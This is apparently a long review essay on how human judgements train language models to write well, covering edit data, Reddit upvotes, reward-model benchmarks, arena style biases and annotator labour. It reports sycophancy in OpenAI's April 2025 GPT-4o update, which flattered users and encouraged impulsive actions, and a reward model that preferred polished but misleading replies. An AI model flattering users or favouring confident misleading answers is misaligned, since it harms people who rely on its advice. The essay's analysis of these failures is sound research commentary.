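The selected edits ranked first for all three kinds of writing and both language models, but by wider margins for fiction and for GPT-4o. The paper suggests that the margin was narrower for Llama because the reward model had seen none of its text during training. This is hard to reconcile with the first LAMP paper, which counts 296 paragraphs by Llama. The larger share of fiction in the training data more plausibly explains the better results on fiction.

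LAMP's editors had the same kind of training as these nine writers, so the result doesn't show what general readers or professionals from another tradition would have chosen.

### What an edit adds to a choice

An editor leaves most of a paragraph alone, so the changes show which words the editor objected to, whereas a choice between two responses doesn't. The edit also supplies a better version. In one LAMP draft, a character got a break from "the unsaid words that floated between them". The editor gave the character time to think instead, and explained that she hadn't told the others her boyfriend was black. Choosing between drafts could not have added this detail unless one of them already contained it.

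Writers' rewrites seem to be worth more than their marking of which passages are weak. In the blind ranking of LAMP paragraphs, half of the model-written edits used passages that a writer had marked, and in the other half the model found the weak passages itself. Both kinds averaged a rank of 1.99. So the language models could find roughly the right places but could not repair them as well as a writer. They were good at simplifying purple prose but poor at adding specific detail. For example, where a writer gave a character the habit of leaving a 22% tip, the model only rephrased the original sentence.

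The reward model learned from the paragraphs before and after editing and from the scores, but not from the writers' marks or categories. Only the fine-tuned editing models learned from the full record. Chakrabarty and colleagues did not train a reward model on the same writers' choices between unedited drafts, so their results show that edits can work as training data but not that they work better than choices. Other researchers have since tried to use edits more fully. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) combines three uses of edits, as preferences, as examples to imitate and as a source of reward.

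*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) gives some support for learning from examples of expert judgement as well as from written rules. The researchers tried to make language models match nine experts' evaluations of proposals, and found that spelling out the experts' criteria and reasoning did not consistently help. A few examples could bring a model closer to an expert, but the results were unstable and depended heavily on which examples were used. Some experts were also much harder to match than others, which is a problem for LAMP's reward model because it reduces 18 writers' judgements to a single score.

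A writer who edits a language model's paragraph sentence by sentence usually keeps its events and structure, and may also keep some of its style. *Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reports earlier findings that people considered their edited drafts authentic even when a style-measuring program still found traces of the language model. If the LAMP edits left such traces, the reward model learned to treat them as part of good writing.

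*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) avoids this by starting from finished expert writing, including prize-winning fiction. It trains one language model to write scoring criteria that separate the experts' texts as widely as possible from a second model's attempts. It then trains the second model to score well on those criteria, and repeats the cycle until the criteria no longer separate the model's texts from the experts'. The paper reports large gains over the starting model in fiction, academic papers and Wikipedia sections. But like Synthetic Mirror, the method treats the expert's text as always better, so the criteria could reward signs of human authorship that are unrelated to quality. The paper also warns that the criteria may be biased towards the paper's own model and do not yet fully capture what makes the experts' writing good.

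## Models trained on the votes of readers and users

Readers and users give their opinions for free when they upvote stories on forums, pick winners on websites that compare chatbots, or click the thumbs-up under an answer they like. A developer can collect hundreds of thousands of these judgements, while the 18 writers who edited LAMP produced about a thousand examples and earned about $4 per paragraph. But the developer has little control over who votes or what they think they are judging.

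### Upvotes on Reddit stories

On r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum with 18.9 million subscribers, users write stories in reply to short premises and readers upvote the ones they like. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) turned these upvotes into preference data. A reader who upvotes one story may never have opened the others, and an early story has longer to collect votes, so the researchers needed rules for deciding when a difference in upvotes counts as a preference.

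Both stories in a pair answer the same prompt, have at least ten upvotes each, and run from 50 to about 1,500 words. The winner must lead by at least a quarter of its own upvotes, so a story with 100 can be paired with one that has 70 but not 80. The winner must also have been posted later, so it can't have won only by being available for longer. The longer story won in 65% of the pairs that met these conditions, so Fein and colleagues discarded pairs until the numbers of longer and shorter winners balanced. They kept 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later ones for testing.

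This filtering improved accuracy more than extra data did. When the researchers trained a small reward model on 1.03 million pairs without balancing story lengths, its accuracy on the balanced test levelled off at 70%, and it usually chose the longer story. With 395,000 pairs selected without regard to posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%. The best reward models trained on the filtered pairs reached 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose LLM judge at the time, reached 73% without training on the votes.

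Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs to see what the voters liked. Winning stories often had a twist, a clever punchline or wordplay, while many losing stories felt dry or were hard to follow. Bad grammar rarely explained a loss. So the votes reflect taste, but only the taste of one forum. Readers who reward punchlines may not reward the subtext that the experts in *Art or Artifice?* looked for.

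The researchers then tested the reward model on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model rated them. Forty-six crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared the highest- and lowest-rated stories for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They chose the highest-rated story 57% of the time and the lowest-rated 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

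The drop from 78% to 57% looks worse than it is, because a Reddit label combines many people's votes and exists only where the lead was clear, whereas the 57% counts individual choices. If each worker independently had a 58% chance of agreeing with the model, a majority of 11 workers would agree with it about 71% of the time. But the model had an easy task, which was to separate the best of 64 stories from the worst. It was trained on stories by human amateurs, which probably differ from one another more than 64 answers by language models to one prompt. The crowdworkers were also different people from the voters. Fein and colleagues cite figures suggesting that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and note that people upvote partly for social reasons.

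### Reward models on stories without obvious errors

Most reward models learn from preferences between answers to all kinds of requests, and the worse answer is often plainly wrong. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance and the research group M-A-P, describes a test of whether such models can judge writing when neither text has an obvious fault. According to the paper, reward models reach 95% on RewardBench, an established test that focuses on safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions.

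The new test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses. Two creative writing instructors planned the tasks, which cover 51 kinds of writing, from poems to advertising copy. Twenty language models wrote the responses, and an automatic filter removed any with serious errors in grammar or fact. Eleven annotators from a professional annotation service then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. The annotators had passed a test in criticising creative texts and received eight hours of training, which puts them between crowdworkers and professional writers. A pair entered the test if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

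The researchers tested two types of reward model. A sequence classifier reads a text and outputs a number. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Classifier | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Classifier | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Classifier | 46.8% | 51.2% |
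| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The classifiers averaged 52.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although RM-Mistral scored 62.6% on 1,200 pairs, far above chance. The paper's summary lists 81.8% for generative reward models, but that is one model's score in one language. The six generative scores average about 65%, and the weakest generative model, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, did worse than RM-Mistral in English. Fourteen LLM judges averaged 53.9%, although the best reached 68.7% in English.

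Some of the published scores look unreliable. AceMath and the larger Skywork model have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error. The paper stresses how widely a model's accuracy varies between genres, and AceMath scores just 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, so that genre probably contains only 11 or 22 pairs. The responses were also loosely matched for length. In English, the lengths of the preferred responses varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

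Even so, the main result is plausible. If most rejected answers in the training data contain errors, a reward model can fit the data by detecting errors, which doesn't help when both texts are correct. The result is also consistent with the failure of some translation metrics to score human translations above machine ones.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which the reward model has to pick the best of four stories and guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o did best among existing systems, at 66.3%. ArmoRM, the best of the conventional reward models, scored 49.7%, and another, QRM, scored just 14.9%. The reward model trained on LAMP's edits scored 24.0%, again chance level, but it had been trained on paragraphs of about 200 words rather than whole stories.

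These scores aren't comparable with accuracy on pairs. For a rough conversion, we can extend the Bradley–Terry model to four options and assume the three rejected stories are equally good. A judge that picks the winner from four stories 66.3% of the time would then pick it from two about 86% of the time. So GPT-4o matched the labels fairly well, although Xia and colleagues describe its score as far too low for practical use.

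GPT-4o may have matched the labels because language models helped produce those labels. Four other models scored the machine-written stories, and people only checked the rankings where the models mostly agreed. When the models strongly disagreed, human annotators ranked the stories. The existing reward models did markedly worse on sets where a human-written story was the winner. Like GPT-4o in the LAMP experiments, they tended to prefer machine-written stories.

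Xia and colleagues then trained their own reward model, StoryReward, on about 100,000 pairs, and its better version scored 75.0%. Only about 6,000 of those pairs came from readers, through readership figures on the Chinese site Douban. For another 30,000, a language model damaged a human-written story, for example by changing the ending, and the original counted as better. About half of the pairs record which of two stories a language model preferred. StoryReward's success is therefore weak evidence for readers' votes as training data. However, it did pass a test based on human rankings. Annotators ranked 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and StoryReward and another reward model each chose one. StoryReward's choice ranked lower than the other model's less than 30% of the time.

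### A vote-trained judge as the standard

A reward model that predicts votes can also replace the voters in later research. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a large judge, called Gold, trained on 21,000 LitBench pairs. Gold agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled more pairs of stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges on those labels. The smaller judges chose between new stories while another language model learned to write, and Gold rated the results.

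Judges that reasoned before answering matched Gold's labels more often than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight comparisons, the writer trained by the judge that answered at once received the higher peak rating from Gold. In another test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. So a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs does not show how good a writer it will train. In LitBench, written reasoning lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72%, whereas the best model in *Beyond Correctness* used reasoning. The evidence on whether reasoning helps a model judge prose is therefore mixed, and the effect depends on how the developer trains the model.

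Each step in this chain reduces agreement with the readers who voted. If a small judge agrees with Gold 83% of the time, Gold agrees with the voters 79% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the small judge agrees with the voters about 69% of the time. The errors probably overlap, so the real figure may be higher.

No person judged the finished stories. In one of the main comparisons, 94% of the writer's stories at its highest-rated point began with the same line. Reddit readers would presumably notice, but Gold compares only two stories at a time and cannot detect an opening repeated across many stories. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare writers trained by the two kinds of judge, the writers trained by judges that answered immediately won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show which writers were better. Raychev and colleagues accept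 that their results concern Gold's preferences and do not establish which stories people would like.

### What sways voters in a chatbot arena

In a chatbot arena, a user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The best-known arena, LM Arena, ranks the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The edit-trained reward model predicted votes from LM Arena no better than chance.

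The largest recent analysis of such votes comes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on French conversations. They extended the Bradley–Terry formula to include differences in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB + w × d)))

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some feature, such as the amount of bold type, and w is the weight that best fits the votes. With several features, each has its own weight. The scores rA and rB then estimate how much voters like each model apart from the measured features.

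When the formula included all the features at once, the odds of winning rose by 11% for a typical difference (one standard deviation) in bold type, 8% for the same size of difference in length and 17% in variety of vocabulary. These effects are small in a single vote, where an 11% rise in the odds turns an even chance into 52.6%, but they add up across a whole ranking. Adjusting for style moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. GPT-5.3, which writes more concisely, rose 43 places, while gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48. Bold type was also associated with winning when people had asked for a piece of writing, where it is usually less useful than in an explanation.

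Formatted answers may win because voters respond to how they look, which would be a bias, or because better models also organise their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell from the votes which explanation was right, and suggest an experiment that changes the presentation and keeps the content the same. Adjusting for formatting alone did not bring the ranking closer to results on seven tests of ability in areas such as science and coding, though those tests could not have settled a question of taste. The importance of varied vocabulary is more encouraging for anyone who cares about prose, since readers have to read an answer to notice it, but technical terms can also raise the measure of variety.

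According to *RSI Arena* (2026), LM Arena has adjusted its default ranking for length and formatting since May 2025. The adjustment does not change the votes, so a developer who trains on the raw votes still teaches a model to use more bold type.

Asking annotators to apply detailed criteria and justify every choice may also reduce their preference for longer replies. *SocialArena* (2026) describes a comparison of role-playing models that used this method. The longer reply won only 51% of the time, compared with 65% in the unbalanced Reddit pairs. But the replies were short to begin with, so the justifications may not have caused the difference.

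A confident tone is harder to measure than bold type. *SocialArena* lists it as a known weakness of arenas, but its role-playing task could not test for it. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's early reward model, which scored polished but misleading replies above honest admissions of ignorance. Lambert adds prefix bias, where the opening of a response influences the choice too much. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French arena, warns that users may think a faster answer is more fluent or reliable, whatever it contains.

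### The pull of familiar phrasing

A preference for familiar wording, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*, matters more for literary taste than a preference for lists. They argue that people systematically favour text that feels familiar, in line with findings from cognitive psychology, and report finding the bias in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding as a tendency among annotators to choose the response to which an untuned language model assigns a higher probability, even when both responses are equally correct.

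Zhang and colleagues say that this bias plays a central part in mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving much the same answer. The mathematics of RLHF shows how a slight preference can have a large effect. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the ideal trained model follows this rule:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose labellers give each text a small bonus for familiarity, equal to α times the logarithm of its starting probability. The rule then becomes:

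trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

For example, a starting model might end a sentence with a stock phrase 60% of the time and an equally good but fresher one 40% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3. Labellers would choose the stock phrase only 52% of the time under the Bradley–Terry formula, but the trained model would use it 77% of the time, because 0.6³ is more than three times 0.4³. These numbers are invented. Collecting more labels from the same people would not remove the effect, because a reward model that learned their preferences perfectly would also learn the bonus.

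Professional writers may feel the same pull, since nothing in this explanation is specific to crowdworkers or general readers. But the professionals who edited LAMP removed many clichés, so they can at least resist the pull when they are looking for it.

Stock phrasing has other causes besides labels. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced one model's tendency to write about lighthouses and men called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning on examples preserved variety, which training on preferences then reduced. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some fine-tuned models were more varied than the text they were meant to match.

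Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no new labels or training. The user asks the model for several responses, with a probability for each. This can bring out less typical answers, but someone still has to decide which are good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies can also learn from the people who use their products. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI published two accounts. The shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. The fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the decision step by step.

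The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including new ways to use feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes user feedback probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

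Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's automatic tests, none of which specifically measured flattery. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in ordinary use, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but they were not required to check for flattery. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model.

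OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. As well as complimenting users, the update had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It promised to treat problems with a model's personality or behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if user tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also began adding tests for flattery to its review process and planned an optional early trial for some users. In the shorter account, it said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

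A vote given straight after an answer is a poor measure of tact, which includes knowing when to encourage someone and when to disagree. A user who has just been flattered may vote for the answer and not discover until later that the advice was bad. Collecting more votes would not correct this bias, because millions of users can share it. A reader who was not part of the conversation might notice the flattery more easily.

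These users were unpaid, had asked their own questions, had a stake in the answers and clicked only if they wanted to. Paid crowdworkers who follow instructions and judge strangers' conversations may make different mistakes, so the episode is weak evidence about paid annotation. The effect of user feedback is also hard to isolate, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and is the only source for most of the details.

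OpenAI describes the expert testers as experienced model designers who had absorbed its written principles for how models should behave, and says their work involves "judgment and taste". They were closer to Coyne's annotators who extend the designers' judgement than to novelists or editors. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automatic tests and user trials over these testers. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic to the company, noting that it is very hard to pin down what is wrong with an odd model and that relying on such impressions feels risky. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. Their correct warning is reason enough to think their impressions deserved a closer look, but without that number we can't tell how far to trust them in future.

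### What votes offer that experts cannot

General readers are most of the audience for most writing. If a developer wants stories that Reddit's readers enjoy, those readers' upvotes are direct evidence, while a panel of MFA-trained readers could only guess what they like. People who vote on a fiction forum have also chosen to read fiction and don't earn money by skimming it, so they may read more carefully than some Mechanical Turk workers did.

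Mass votes also cover far more kinds of writing than a small panel could. *Beyond Correctness* reports that writing, including emails, speeches and letters as well as fiction, makes up over 40% of people's use of language models. No panel of 18 writers knows what the readers of all this writing need. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) calls users the best experts on the responses to their own requests. Someone who asks for a wedding speech, for example, knows the couple, unlike an editor.

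A large collection can also serve purposes its builders did not plan. *compar:IA* accepts that style, speed and flattery influence the votes, but argues that publishing the data lets others measure and correct these biases. Zilinskas and colleagues needed over 100,000 votes to estimate several overlapping effects of style together. With a few hundred expert judgements, they could not have separated an 11% rise in the odds from noise.

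But even a large number of these votes is not a representative sample, because Reddit's voters, arena visitors and people who click thumbs up or down all chose to take part. They therefore lack the authority that Coyne reserves for a representative public. Averaging their votes also hides the differences among them. OpenAI acknowledged in its shorter account that one default personality could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

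Attempts to improve the quality of user votes can make this worse. Cai and Li propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and then estimating how attentive each user is:

chance of choosing the stronger model = 1/2 + attentiveness × (p − 1/2)

Here p is the share of comparisons the stronger model would win if every user paid attention. If p is 0.7, a fully attentive user chooses the stronger model 70% of the time, and a user who clicks at random chooses it 50% of the time. The developer keeps the labels of users who seem attentive and discards the rest.

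This works well if everyone has roughly the same taste. But suppose a careful reader prefers the weaker model's plainer prose and chooses it 70% of the time. Attentiveness cannot fall below 0 in this formula, so the best fit for that reader is 0, the same as for someone who clicks at random, and the filter would discard the reader's choices. Cai and Li suggest grouping users when their requests differ. Grouping them by taste as well would keep this reader's choices, but the developer would then have to decide which group's taste the model should learn.

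## The hiring of writers and other professionals to train models

Companies that supply AI developers with training data began advertising for creative writers in 2023. By late 2026 they were also recruiting doctors, litigators and improv actors, and investors valued the largest of these companies at $20 billion or more. Their growth shows that developers will pay for expertise. It is weaker evidence that developers will pay for taste, because they have different reasons for hiring a doctor to check medical advice and a novelist to judge a short story.

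### From creative writers to specialist tutors

In May 2023 Scale AI, which had helped supply InstructGPT's labellers, advertised a job called "AI training for creative writers". According to Quartz, it offered $25 to $50 an hour and sought people with master's degrees or doctorates. The Star's *AI companies are hiring writers to improve the tech's language and creativity* (2023) reports that Appen, an Australian data company, wanted someone who could write and edit short stories, novels, screenplays and poems.

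Some of these jobs had as much to do with language as with literature, and developers may simply have needed good writing in a particular language. Remotasks, Scale's site for small tasks, wanted creative writers in Xhosa, Slovenian and Malayalam, and Appen said it needed writers fluent in languages other than English.

The clearest date for the move to specialists is 12 September 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, emailed its data annotators to say that it was shrinking its team of generalists. It laid off at least 500 people, according to a Business Insider story that Engadget's *xAI reportedly laid off at least 500 AI tutors working on Grok* summarises. The next day xAI announced that it would expand its team of specialist "tutors" tenfold. In the announcement, which Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025) reproduces, xAI listed science and technology,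 finance, medicine and safety, and promised "many more" fields, but did not mention writing.

In early 2026 xAI recruited comedians to make its chatbot Grok funnier, as well as accountants and scientists. Perfil's *xAI frena la contratación de especialistas para entrenar a Grok* reports that by June the company had paused hiring specialists, partly because its personnel department could not keep up with the applications. Perfil's unnamed sources called the pause temporary. They also described another round of layoffs in March, so xAI's move toward specialists has not been steady.

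Most of xAI's competitors hire through outside firms. Mercor began in 2023 by finding work for freelance programmers and now supplies experts in many fields to AI developers. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the company announced new funding at a valuation of $20 billion, about twice its value a year earlier. Its co-founder Brendan Foody claims annualised gross revenue of $3 billion. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) repeats that claim and gives an estimated value of $24 billion for Mercor's rival Surge AI. It also gives a value of about $29 billion for Scale in June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of the company.

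Scale finds its experts through a platform called Outlier. Outlier says it has registered more than 900,000 "experts" in 52 countries and paid them over $600 million, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. That averages less than $700 each, so most have probably done very little work. Handshake, a hiring platform, also connects people with AI laboratories.

### What hired writers do

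Robin Palmer, a Hollywood screenwriter and author, spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing through Mercor. In May 2026 she described the work in CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. She reads a model's output much as she would a student's, asking whether the structure works, how good the characterisation is and whether the transitions are clumsy. Her questions overlap with the ones that writers composed for *Art or Artifice?*.

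The work on Outlier is more standardised. Under its general instructions, workers read a conversation, decide which of two responses is better and justify the choice. A Spanish mathematician who has done tasks in mathematics, programming and Spanish told La Nación that he first checks each response against the project's criteria. These include whether the response follows the instructions, whether its facts are right, whether the formatting is good and whether its level of formality suits the request, the only one of these that comes close to a matter of taste.

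Often the worker also writes the prompt, and in that case at least one of the two responses must contain an error. This rule helps a developer find a model's weak points, but the error usually determines which response wins, so the worker's taste has little effect on the choice. *Beyond Correctness* found that many reward models do little better than chance when neither text has an obvious fault, and pairs collected under this rule would not help them judge such texts better.

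Job advertisements for AI trainers often describe editorial work. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (June 2026) gives examples that call for "accuracy, clarity, and natural flow" or for highly creative original writing. The four freelance journalists interviewed for it had very different jobs. Khaleda Khan spent six months at xAI, where she corrected transcripts, traced the sources of Grok's claims and flagged unnatural phrasing and problems with tone. She called this "being an editor of a robot" and said that many of her colleagues were writers.

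Bettina Blass, a German journalist, worked with the startup tisix.io on a tool that turns press releases and police alerts into news articles. She wrote the tool's rules, including the "inverted pyramid", which puts the most important facts first. This resembles writing a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring outputs, because both require professionals to put their knowledge into words. The inverted pyramid is easy to state, but it would be much harder to write a rule explaining why one opening sentence is better than another with the same facts in the same order.

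The other two journalists hardly used their journalism training. Darius Osborne checks AI-generated videos and prompts for Meta, looking for visual flaws and inappropriate content, and said he felt he was not using journalism skills at all. Bisma Farooq, who works in India, anonymised images and flagged incorrect language in Urdu and English for Invisible Technologies.

Outlier, too, advertises to journalists, doctoral students and librarians. But Qubit's *Emberek százezrei kapnak fizetést azért, hogy a te családi Facebook-fotóid alapján tanítsák* (2026) reports that seven of ten workers whom the Guardian interviewed said they routinely browsed social media profiles for material to label. A company can therefore truthfully say that journalists trained its model even if none of them judged any writing.

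### Checking an answer and judging a page

Foody told CBS News that Mercor hires everyone from "chess champions to wine hobbyists", so that models can give better advice about a chess match or a wine for dinner. His examples illustrate separate reasons for hiring experts, since a program can test advice about a chess move but cannot settle which wine goes best with dinner.

In some fields, crowdworkers cannot tell whether an answer is right. The essayist circe describes in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* how a friend trained models in mathematics on Outlier, a job that requires the worker to follow the mathematics. The friend set a problem with a single final answer, and the model tried to produce the reasoning that led to it. If the reasoning failed, he marked and corrected the first wrong line, and the model continued from there. Reaching a sound proof usually took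 up to three or four corrections.

Mike Prokop, an anaesthesiologist who works with Mercor, told CBS News that he teaches models to reason like an expert so that they don't present falsehoods as facts. The Pulitzer Center links the demand for more technical trainers to the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The fields that xAI named in 2025 fit this explanation well.

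Judging a short story is different, because any fluent reader can compare two stories and say which is better. The reason to pay a novelist is that she may choose differently. Several of the experiments support this. Published poets barely agreed with students about which poems were creative, and a reward model trained on writers' edits could not predict chatbot users' votes. The evidence therefore favours taste as the reason to hire experts for fiction and poetry. For news it favours both reasons, since Khan's work on Grok involved checking facts as well as phrasing.

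The same evidence gives less support to hiring novelists in particular. Part of the gap between experts and crowdworkers came from crowdworkers who barely read the texts, and a developer might close that part by paying crowdworkers better and checking their work. A novelist's judgement that differs from the crowd's is worth paying for only if the developer wants the model to write for readers who share the novelist's taste.

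### What the work pays

Mercor says the AI training jobs it recruits for pay an average of $105 an hour. That average covers all professions, so it does not show what writers earn. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States that the union conducted with the advocacy group TechEquity.

| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
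|---|---|---|
| Creative writers at Scale AI, 2023 | $25–50 | Quartz |
| Creative writers in Catalan at Remotasks, 2023 | $15.50 | Quartz |
| Creative writers in Turkish at Remotasks, 2023 | $3.24–4.51 | Quartz |
| Tutors at xAI, 2025 | $45–100 | Entrepreneur |
| All AI training jobs at Mercor, 2026 | $105 on average | CBS News |
| Generalists at Mercor, 2026 | $50 | CBS News |
| Psychiatry experts at Mercor, 2026 | Up to $350 | CBS News |
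| Surveyed US data workers | $15 (median) | Communications Workers of America |

Most of these rates come from advertisements or from the companies themselves, and workers can earn less. Circe's friend answered an advertisement for $50 an hour, but half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25. He earned nothing for a problem that the model solved too quickly. The workers in Qubit's account also earned less than Outlier had advertised.

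High hourly pay doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $133 each a day, or an hour and a quarter of work at the average rate. In Europe, 35 Outlier workers in a study by the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works earned an average of €1,214 a month, La Nación reports. A few made over €4,000 and others barely €100.

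An hour at Mercor's average rate costs a developer as much as seven hours at the union survey's median wage, excluding vendors' markups. Suppose everyone labels at the same speed and an expert picks the better of two texts 75% of the time. If seven crowdworkers, judging independently, are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 71% of the time, so the expert is slightly better value. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 87% of the time and the crowd is better value. The higher wage is easiest to justify where crowdworkers share a bias, since extra votes do not correct it.

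### Whether the work leaves room for judgement

These calculations assume that experts can use their skill, and some say the work makes that difficult. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked for a leading AI laboratory through one of the hiring firms. Soon after she started, the client drastically cut the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Her paid work fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks, and she spent much of those two weeks refreshing the screen in case a task appeared.

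Short time limits are also common in cheaper data work. In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had a time allowance said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. The union campaigns for better conditions and so has an interest in the result, but Victoria's account suggests that professionals can face the same problem.

The writers who edited LAMP took about seven minutes over each paragraph. Someone with much less time can still notice a grammar mistake, the length of a response or its use of bold type, but has to read the whole story to judge whether its ending feels earned. Time pressure would therefore push experts towards the features that already sway voters in chatbot arenas. Because everyone on a project has the same time limit, their errors would tend to be in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in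 professional writers, though hurried reading did distort the Mechanical Turk ratings.

Applicants usually have to pass a video interview with an AI avatar. Bianet reports that these avatars assess how logically candidates think from their cadence, enunciation and pacing, as well as from what they say. Mercor says it accepts only 1–2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate selects people for whatever the interview measures. An editor who speaks hesitantly may still edit very well, and a sample edit would test that skill more directly.

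Contracts can end without warning. Circe's friend lost his account after an unspecified violation, and xAI did not renew Khan's contract after six months. An adviser to Yandex, the Russian search company, told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project was over. A company that keeps replacing its annotators loses people who have learned how a model tends to behave.

Job insecurity may also change what annotators are willing to say. On Victoria's project, guidelines kept changing, team leaders rarely answered questions, and people worried that they could lose their place over one poorly rated task. A writer in that position has good reason to choose the response that a reviewer expects. If the reviewer is applying the developer's guidelines, the writer's choices will reflect the developer's opinion rather than the writer's own.

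Circe writes that Outlier forbids workers to talk to one another on the platform. This helps by keeping their judgements independent, as in the Consensual Assessment Technique. But Outlier's workers have to apply a project's criteria instead of their own, and they can't ask a colleague what the criteria mean.

This evidence comes from a few dozen interviews and one survey, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk. Palmer enjoys watching the models improve. Khan and Osborne earned more than journalism had paid them, although Blass and Farooq usually earned less. The lawsuits suggest the complaints are not isolated. In April 2026 Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and intrusive monitoring, and Surge faces a class action over wages, according to Bianet. But neither the interviews nor the lawsuits measure the quality of the labels.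 Outsiders would struggle to measure it, because workers sign non-disclosure agreements and job advertisements seldom name the developer.

### The sellers' case and the missing experiment

Data companies have a financial interest in the idea that experts make models better. In 2023 an Appen spokesperson said that creative writers had "a unique expertise" for producing high-quality training data. Foody (2026), announcing new funding for Mercor in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, claims that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Circe, who trains models on this kind of data, predicts instead that the need for human examples will disappear as models learn to generate their own. Mercor's sales support Foody's claim so far, but they cover every profession, so they don't show whether developers will keep paying for literary judgement.

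Surge AI also publishes a leaderboard that ranks models by their writing. Since Surge sells human judgement to the companies whose models it ranks, the leaderboard is partly an advertisement. A high rank is at best evidence that Surge's raters liked a model's writing, not that their labels would train a model to write better than crowdworkers' labels would. Independent researchers would need the texts, the raters' qualifications and a second ranking by general readers to check even the ranking itself.

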